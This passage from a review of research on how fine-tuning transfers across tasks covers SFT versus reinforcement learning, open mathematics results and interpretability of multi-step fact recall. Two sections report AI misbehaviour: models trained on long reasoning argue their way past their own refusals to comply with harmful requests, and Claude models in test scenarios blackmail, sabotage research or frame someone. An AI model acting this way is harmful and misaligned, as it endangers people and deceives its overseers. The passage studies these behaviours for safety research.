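The dip may mostly reflect a failure to finish answers rather than a loss of knowledge. On GPQA, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 after 20 steps, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The model seems to have learned to reason at the same length as its teacher before it learned to reach a conclusion. In one early attempt at a geometry problem, it ran out of tokens without giving an answer.

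Repeating a smaller set of problems improved transfer more than training once on a larger set, although people often blame repetition for memorisation. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through all 20,000 gave 46.8%. Scores fell broadly only when the researchers combined 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate.

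Jin and colleagues found what looks like the opposite because their test contradicts the training data. Every training solution in their card game treats a king as 10, so more training strengthens a habit that lowers test scores. The habit of checking one's algebra doesn't conflict with anything in a science exam.

### What the solutions contained

Ren and colleagues also varied the solutions. One version kept the mathematics problems and final explanations but removed the long exploratory reasoning before them. Another used human-written solutions to the same problems, many of them short or missing steps. A third replaced mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 59 from 4, 7 and 9, for example, a player might try 4 × 9 + 7, get 43, and then try 7 × 9 − 4. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-weight model.

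| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

All of these are SFT, and three of them use the same mathematics problems, yet the final programming scores range from 20.4% to 55.1%. Someone who tested only the human solutions would have concluded that SFT on mathematics damages performance in every other field.

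The Countdown result is the most surprising. Training on solutions to this toy arithmetic game nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and also improved its programming and science scores. Chu and colleagues used an almost identical card game, and SFT on it looked like pure memorisation. However, they trained without long exploratory solutions and tested whether the model would follow a changed rule. Ren and colleagues didn't test for this, so their Countdown model might well fail such a test too.

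Transfer also worked in the other direction. Training on long solutions to programming problems raised the AIME24 score from 14.7% to 60.3% and the GPQA score from 41.8% to 62.5%.

Cao and colleagues trained models on deduction, induction and abduction puzzles that contain no facts about the world. They also tested the models on material far from the training data, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy on these realistic tasks rose by up to 14.6 percentage points. Training on deduction again gave the best average, but training on all three kinds of puzzle together gave a slightly lower average than training on any one kind. If each kind taught a separate reasoning skill that the realistic tasks needed, we might have expected the mixture to do best.

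### Small models and a cost in safety

The same eight passes helped a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights very little. Its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME24, and from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench. At the end of training, it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science question. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then proposed checking the same three numbers dozens of times until it reached its length limit.

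The small model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues go too far in describing its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. But it clearly didn't improve as widely as the larger model did.

The improvement from training doesn't depend only on a model's size. InternLM2.5, from another developer, has 20 billion weights, but Countdown training raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Before that training, it was much weaker in mathematics than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Learning to try and check different approaches probably helps little if a model rarely generates good ones.

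Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. The researchers gave them 300 harmful requests and counted how often they fully complied. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on mathematics solutions with long reasoning, but only to 23.3% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. In many responses, the model began with a warning, reasoned that the request was for educational purposes, and then answered it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

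If they're right, this is also transfer, though an unwanted kind. The experiment used base models, which hadn't had the safety training that developers give chat assistants, so we can't infer how much a finished product would lose.

### Why the studies disagree

Training duration explains part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues' SFT model reached 52.0% on AIME24. Ren and colleagues' model, trained from the same base on solutions from the same teacher, exceeded that score between its first and second pass through the data and eventually reached 66.0%. The problems weren't identical, but it looks as though Huan and colleagues tested their model before its performance had finished recovering.

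In Ren and colleagues' own comparison, which used the same problems and the same number of updates for both methods, SFT beat reinforcement learning by 63.3% to 51.2% on GPQA and by 66.0% to 19.7% on AIME24. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME24 with reinforcement learning on the same base model. Each paper's losing method therefore looks undertrained compared with the other paper's version. Ren and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, because they didn't match total computation and the result depends on the reward design.

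The better version of SFT gained 17.6 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and about 20 on GPQA, while the better version of reinforcement learning gained 10.9 and 15. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems and scoring, but it gives no reason to think that SFT transfers worse when the model is capable and the training is long.

The amount of training data also affects transfer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. When the researchers gave SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it transferred about as well. Roughly 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them still helped, perhaps because many contained useful steps. The researchers attribute the improved transfer to the larger dataset,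 which covered more of the rare solution methods.

SFT did better than reinforcement learning with the best mixture of data, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT would have done as well without it. The same issue applies to Ren and colleagues' results, since one of their teacher models was DeepSeek-R1, which developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Part of the dispute is therefore about where good solutions come from rather than how a model learns from them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle images, and narrows the gap between the two methods by filtering the SFT data.

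The advantage of RLVR on causal questions is open to the same doubts, because there too the methods had unequal amounts of training.

Developers often use SFT first and then reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that SFT helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is already strong. According to the survey, some methods seemed to beat this sequence because of bugs in the training software. It also reports that the SFT checkpoint with the best score before reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the best one to start it from.

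### New reasoning, or abilities that were already there?

Countdown solutions contain no chemistry. If training on them raises a science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, the model's knowledge of chemistry must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning must have changed how the model uses it. The model may have learned from the game to search and check its work, or it may already have been able to do both and the training only made it do them more often.

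An average score can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two models each score 15% on AIME24. One has a 15% chance of solving any given problem, while the other always solves the same 15% of problems and no others. In ten attempts at every problem, the first will solve about 80% of them at least once, and the second still only 15%. An improvement to 42% could mean that the first model had become more reliable, but the second would have to solve problems it never could before. Testing a model repeatedly on each problem, before and after training, would help distinguish these cases.

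Some gains may simply come from answering in the expected form. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The 1.7-billion-weight model scored 14.3% before training, and training on mathematics solutions without long reasoning raised this to 27.1%, about the level of guessing. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-weight model from Google, went from 8.2% to 50.3%. Much of that rise is surely real, but the first 17 or so points only brought the model up to the level of guessing.

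The same doubt affects the comparison of data amounts. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues measured the same model at 34.8% on that benchmark, using their own prompts and a sample of the questions. So most of the apparent 36-point gain may come from how the researchers prompted the model and scored its answers.

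One of Cao and colleagues' two teachers, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles, and the researchers kept its wrong solutions in the training data. Yet both student models got their best average on the realistic tasks after training on this teacher's deduction solutions. If the students had learned deduction and then applied it to detective stories, the other, much stronger teacher should probably have helped more.

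This makes a better score in a distant field weaker evidence of a new ability to reason, though the gains are just as useful to someone who wants a science question answered. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give quite direct evidence, in one case, that the effects of fine-tuning depend on earlier training. They found that identical fine-tuning could lead two models to adopt different values, depending on which documents the models had trained on beforehand.

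### Training on the test scenario, or on something else

That result concerns a model's values and behaviour, where a narrow fix can also be mistaken for a general improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in its Claude models. The tests put the model in invented situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of fine-tuning.

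| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row's training data, a person faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice in a conversation, whereas in the tests the model faces a dilemma itself and can act on it. Training on these conversations still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests.

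Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the original tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on those tests but didn't improve the audit results. The model trained on giving advice did best overall in the audits. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

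The quality of the explanations in training data seems to matter at least as much as the data's distance from the test. The advice data were further from the test, but they were also better written. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

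The effects of training on other material also carried over to new situations. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although they hadn't written the stories with blackmail in mind. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used only two kinds of Claude model, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

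A model may misbehave even when it can identify what it should do, so misbehaviour isn't the same as poor reasoning. But here too, researchers could distinguish a narrow fix from a general improvement only by testing outside the training scenario.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Memorised answers are a concern with any published benchmark, but much less so with problems nobody had solved when the model was trained. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, describes how an internal model solved or made major progress on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Among other things, the model proved that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central question in group theory, and disproved a long-standing conjecture by Alain Connes. It also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that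 lets a computer check every step.

A much larger release followed in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports 372 groups of related results from roughly 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

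A problem listed as open may already have been solved, so testing a model on open problems requires a careful check of the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten problems from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, the mathematician who keeps the list soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. The same mathematician later helped to verify a real result, a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946.

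A model cannot recall an answer that is really new. It may still recall theorems and techniques and combine them, but people do this too, and Hüyük and colleagues define reasoning as combining familiar components in new ways. These results are much stronger evidence of reasoning than a high score on new questions about free delivery, and they show that language models can do more than repeat what they have seen.

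The ten results are much weaker evidence about transfer. OpenAI's account of them doesn't describe the training that produced the model's ability. It could have come from pretraining on mathematical papers, SFT on worked proofs, reinforcement learning with a proof checker, or all three. If the model was trained to prove theorems, then an open problem in mathematics is a new problem in a familiar field, and it would count as in-domain in many of the papers on transfer. To find out what one stage of training contributed, someone would have to test the model on the same open problems before and after that stage.

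Successes chosen from many attempts also don't show how reliable a model is. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems its model had tried without success before the August announcement. The October figures suggest a success rate of roughly 9%, which is remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but the rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. In *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a collection of open problems for testing AI, Epoch AI treats the earlier results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. It grades its own problems by how much mathematicians would value a solution.

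## Why transfer succeeds or fails: theory and the inside of the model

A test score can show that training on one relationship helped with another, but not why. To find the reason, some researchers study learners simple enough to analyse mathematically. Others read or change the numbers that pass between the layers of trained models.

### Learning a ranking with an exception

In an imaginary league of nine teams, A to I, each team beats the next one down. A learner sees only the results between neighbours and has to predict the other matches, such as A against C. Psychologists call this task transitive inference and have studied it in people, monkeys, rats, fish and wasps. It has the same form as inductive transfer.

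A learner can pass this test by just scoring each team and picking the one with the higher score, so a correct prediction for A against C is weak evidence that a model combined two steps.

Scores stop being enough when there is an upset. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, add one, in which F beats D. Now D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The learner has to memorise something. In their model, its prediction for team j against team k is

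r_j − r_k + t_jk

where r_j and r_k are the teams' scores and t_jk is an entry in a lookup table. A positive total means that j wins. The lookup entry is zero for any match outside the training data, so the scores alone decide those matches.

Many combinations of scores and lookup entries fit the training results. The learner picks the one that minimises

2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared scores) + 1/α × (sum of squared lookup entries)

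The number α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the learner represents a pair of teams. When α is low, lookup entries are hard to learn, so the learner relies on scores. It memorises more as α increases. The table gives the scores calculated from this formula.

| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
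| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

At α = 0 there is no lookup table, so D, E and F tie and the learner never fits the loop. In the other two rows the learner fits every training result, but the upset distorts the ranking. F wins two of its three training matches and D loses two of its three, so F ends up above D. This lowers C, whose only win is against D, and raises G, whose only loss is to F. At α = 0.5 the learner predicts that G beats C, although C is four places higher.

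The prediction for C against G flips at α = 1/3. Simple neural networks usually have an α below about 0.3, so they would still predict this match correctly, but by a smaller margin. At α = 0.15, the upset cuts C's lead over G from 0.70 to 0.30.

Developers often penalise large weight changes during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. This tends to help on new data from the training domain. In Cheng and Lippl's analysis, however, a strong enough penalty makes the learner get C against G wrong even at α = 0.15, and a stronger one makes it forget that D beats E and E beats F.

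They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion weights on questions such as whether the Marysville Mudskippers will beat the Ogden Railspikes. Without an upset, the models mostly predicted unseen matches better than chance. With an upset, they still beat chance for teams on the same side of the loop, such as A and C. For teams on opposite sides, some models did well and others fell below 50%. When the researchers trained only the output layer, a stronger penalty eventually reversed the prediction for C against G but never for A against C, as the theory predicts. This is the least surprising agreement, because training only the output layer is very close to the mathematical model. The theory didn't explain how results varied with the settings of LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights.

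When the league contains a loop, logic doesn't guarantee that "C beats G" is the correct answer. Cheng and Lippl checked the transitive guess on poker hands, where such loops occur, and found that it was usually right.

### True inferences and false ones from the same process

Suppose we fine-tune a model on three sentences: Alice lives in France, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in France. The model may then answer that Raul speaks French, which no training sentence states. If we replace the second sentence with "Alice codes in Java", the model may answer that Raul codes in Java. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism produces both answers. The model links two facts because they occur with the same person, whether or not the facts are related.

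The researchers tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each dataset had a list of invented people and five pairs, such as five cities and the languages spoken there. The training data gave both halves of a pair for a fifth of the people and only the first half for the rest. The researchers then tested the models on the missing halves. They ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. A model that ranked the five languages above the other answers, but in random order, would give the correct language an average rank of 2.

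With real cities and languages, the averages ran from 0 to 0.13, so the right answer almost always came first. With arbitrary pairs, such as sports and kinds of music, or cities and the wrong languages, 17 of the 20 averages were still below 2. The models learned the link from complete information about as few as four people per pair.

"Hallucination" may be a harsh word for this. If everyone in the data who lives in France also codes in Java, it is reasonable to guess that Raul does too. The data support the Java inference exactly as well as the French one, and we need outside knowledge to tell which one is sensible. The stronger results for real pairs probably reflect what the models had already learned in pretraining.

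Huang and colleagues also worked out why training fills in the missing half. A simplified version of their argument uses a small table, where 1 means "true" and x is the entry missing from the training data.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | x |

A learner that minimises the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x², sets x to 0 and infers nothing about Raul. Another learner might minimise the *nuclear norm*, which is smaller when the columns of a table repeat the same pattern. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 1, so this learner concludes that Raul codes in Java. It would infer "speaks French" in the same way, because the calculation doesn't use the meaning of the words.

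A detail of the model's construction determines which of these it does. Part of a transformer (the network behind almost all language models) multiplies two matrices together. Theorists often simplify by merging them into one, which doesn't change what the model can express. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model, ordinary training favours a small nuclear norm when the matrices are separate and a small sum of squares when they are merged. In their experiment, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

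So two models can have the same capacity and the same perfect training score, but only one of them transfers. That model hasn't necessarily reasoned, since it would have accepted Java just as readily. A transfer test can expose this if it includes cases where the association gives the wrong answer, such as a question stating that Raul lives in France but grew up speaking only Spanish.

### Changing which behaviour a model shows

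Both of these theories are about what a model learns from new data. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which the model learns almost nothing new. It may already be capable of several behaviours, and reinforcement learning may mainly change which one it shows. Training makes a behaviour more common if it earns rewards on the training tasks, even if it does badly elsewhere.

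The demonstration used models deliberately built to behave differently depending on a label in the prompt. Reinforcement learning under one label improved accuracy there and reduced it to zero under the other, and the same happened when the labels were swapped. Because the questions were identical under both labels, the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

The setup is artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues accept that natural failures may look quite different. It proves that this kind of failure can happen, but not that it is common. It also suggests a simple check, asking the training questions again without the features that mark them as training questions. If accuracy collapses, the training probably taught the model when to use an ability it already had.

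### Facts that don't reach the layers that use them

A transformer turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it through a stack of layers that each update it. In a technique called patching, researchers copy a representation from one place, write it in somewhere else and see whether the answer changes.

In July 2026, researchers used patching to study why fine-tuned models can recall new facts but not combine them. They taught Qwen models 1,000 facts from a biomedical database, for example that a tissue expresses a gene and that a drug targets that gene. The models could recall almost all of these facts. The researchers then named the tissue and asked for the drug, so the models had to identify the gene without stating it.

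For each question, the researchers copied the representation of the item named in the question (here the tissue) from one layer into another. They tried every pair of layers and counted the question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer. As a control, they inserted the representation from an unrelated question. The table shows percent accuracy on the two-step questions.

| Model size | No change | With written reasoning | Unrelated representation | Own representation, moved |
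|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Assuming that a model that knows every fact should answer every question, moving the representation between layers recovered 39% to 48% of the shortfall. Moves from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The researchers conclude that the model had stored the facts, but that they weren't available in the middle layers, where it combines them.

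These recovery rates are inflated. The 3-billion-weight model has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 layer pairs to try for each question, and a question counted as recovered if any one pair worked. The control put the unrelated representation back into the layer it came from, which allowed only 36 tries per question. It still raised accuracy by 7 points, which suggests that some of the gain comes from disturbing the model many times and keeping the best result.

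A second experiment avoids this problem. During fine-tuning, the researchers pushed each item's middle-layer representation to resemble its representation in a later layer. They added no two-step questions and did no patching at test time. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 13.2% to 15.7% for a Llama model of the same size. Doing the same for the words just before the item had no effect. This is better evidence that the location of a fact matters, but the models still got over 80% of the questions wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that location is the whole problem.

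### Why the second step fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch, so they knew exactly how each fact had appeared in its training data. The facts used meaningless symbols, but an equivalent pair in English would be "Ana's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's home city is Oslo". The two-step question would then be "What is the home city of Ana's teacher?"

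The training data included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. About 95% of them also appeared as steps in two-step training questions, and the other 5% appeared only on their own. The test covered all four combinations of the two kinds of fact. The last column shows accuracy for a modified model, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in two-step questions | Also in two-step questions | Perfect | 100% |
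| Only alone | Also in two-step questions | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Also in two-step questions | Only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Only alone | Only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The model can use a fact it has only seen alone as the first step of its reasoning, but not as the second.

To find out why, the researchers converted the representations at each layer into words, as the model's final layer does. By the fifth layer, the representation converted to the person in the middle (Ben). They then replaced this representation of Ben with one from another fact that leads to him, such as "Cara's brother is Ben". Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct, and accuracy on new two-step questions improved at about the same time. The model had apparently come to represent Ben in the same way whichever fact led to him.

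That accounts for the first step. The second depends on which layers retrieve the fact. When the model is given "Ben's home city" on its own, the lower layers retrieve Oslo and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In the two-step question, the lower layers have to identify Ben first, so the upper layers have to retrieve his home city. They have not learned to do that for facts that appeared in training only on their own.

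Zhang and colleagues support this by showing that a linear formula can almost perfectly predict the final representation from the fifth layer's representation for single facts, but does much less well for two-step questions. Other explanations would also fit this result, since a two-step question leaves more work to do after the fifth layer. More convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which they gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. The model improved substantially on the tests it had been failing, although it saw no new two-step questions.

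The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so a fact that those layers learn on its own is also available on the second pass. Looping also worked on real facts written in ordinary language, though less well. When the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy was 62% to 79%, depending on the model and the first fact.

Written reasoning probably helps for a similar reason. Once a model has written "Ben", the name re-enters at the first layer, and the lower layers can look up his home city as usual. This explanation applies less well to the candy puzzle, which doesn't depend on stored facts.

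### One shared fact or two separate ones

A model that has learned "A is B" usually can't answer questions that go from B to A, but training that hides parts of each sentence can fix this. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether the improved models store one fact that works in both directions or a separate fact for each direction.

The researchers recorded the model's representation just before it answered the forward question and again just before it answered the reverse. If the two questions drew on one shared fact, these representations should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts, but they were far apart. The researchers then subtracted the reverse representation from the forward one and trained a simple classifier to distinguish this difference from the difference between the representations of two separate facts. For a Gemma model, the classifier couldn't distinguish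 reversals from unrelated facts. For BERT, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

Both results suggest two separate entries. But the distances are hard to interpret because the forward and reverse questions have different answers, so the representations just before the answer should differ even if they come from a single stored fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues say a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

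### Relationships that a model can invert and combine

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found a similar but more complicated link. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained models with about 206 million weights on facts about who is whose husband, wife, mother, father, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half of the families, they left out every fact about mothers and fathers. The models could still work these out from the other facts. For example, if Ann's husband is Bob and Bob's son is Cy, then Cy's father is Bob.

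The researchers trained 27 models, varying the penalty on large weights. All 27 reached 100% on the training data. With a small penalty, every model did badly on the missing facts. With a larger one, some still did badly while others got almost all of them right, even when only the random start differed. The penalty therefore helped here, whereas it did harm in Cheng and Lippl's league. This may be because the families contain no exceptions to memorise.

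Kim and colleagues compared the models' internals by testing whether a table of numbers could represent each relationship. In the simplest case, the table for "husband" has a row and a column for each person and a 1 where Ann's row meets Bob's column. Swapping rows and columns puts the 1 in Bob's row and Ann's column, which gives the table for "wife". If the "mother" table has a 1 in Cy's row and Ann's column, multiplying it by the "husband" table puts a 1 in Cy's row and Bob's column, which gives the table for "father".

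The model represents each person as a list of 896 numbers instead of a single row, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers fitted a table for each relationship using 125 families and tested it on another 125. In the middle layers of a model that had succeeded on the missing facts, the tables gave the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. Swapping and multiplying the tables also worked in those layers. In a model that had failed, the tables worked poorly in every layer.

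A table with 896 rows and 896 columns has about 800,000 numbers, so the fitting procedure could have created the pattern it was meant to detect. The failed model is a good control because the same procedure found little of that pattern in it.

Kim and colleagues also changed single facts. They retrained part of a model until it named a different husband for Ann, then asked about the consequences, such as who the new husband's wife is and who her children's father is. Both kinds of model learned the new husband, but only the successful ones usually updated the other facts. Across models, the accuracy of the tables was closely related to how well changes spread (R² = 0.94). This correlation doesn't prove that the tables cause changes to spread, since the same training conditions could have produced both.

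Kim and colleagues tested whether one fixed difference could turn any person's representation into that of their relative, and this mostly failed even in the model where the tables worked. Looking for a characteristic difference can therefore miss a relationship that a model can invert, which also affects how we read Coda-Forno and colleagues' classifier. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and compared different representations.

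### Can the inside of a model separate a method from a rule?

We can't tell from questions about Anna and Dave whether the model uses the fixed rule or the general method of applying the stated conditions. Could we tell by looking inside the model?

In principle, a researcher could find where the model represents Dave's threshold, patch in another number, and see whether the answer changes. But this is nearly the same as changing the threshold in the prompt, a behavioural test that is much easier to do. Patching is more useful for intermediate results that never appear in the text, such as whether Anna and Bill are both happy. Even for these, the fixed rule calculates much the same thing on the questions it was made for.

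The studies above mostly used internal evidence to explain differences that tests had already revealed. Kim and colleagues, for instance, chose their successful and failed models by scores on the missing facts. It would be more convincing to examine models with perfect in-domain scores, predict which ones will transfer, and only then test them out of domain.

Internal evidence is more informative when two models both answer correctly, or when one model answers correctly on two tasks. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined tasks in which a model has to apply one step and then another. It reports that models sometimes compute the intermediate result and sometimes go directly from the question to the answer, with no readily detectable intermediate result. The direct route is more common when a simple shift connects the representation of the question to that of the answer.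 A correct answer to a two-step question therefore doesn't show that the model took two steps. However, the model may have computed an intermediate result that went undetected, and a direct route might still work for every new case of that task.

Finding a neat structure inside a model doesn't show that it learned a general rule either. The family tables work for people the researchers didn't use to fit them, so they are more than a list of memorised pairs. But they cover only eight family relationships, all of which the training data demonstrated in other families. We don't know whether a model that can invert "husband" this way would also invert "employer" after seeing it in only one direction. Until someone tests that, the tables could be eight separate rules, one for each relationship.

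The models were also small, and the clearest explanations come from those trained from scratch on artificial facts. Kim and colleagues say they don't know whether large pretrained models contain similar structures, and think it unlikely that such models store all their knowledge in one form. Patching can also put a model, whatever its size, into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the model then gives the right answer, we know it can use information in that form, but not that it ever does.
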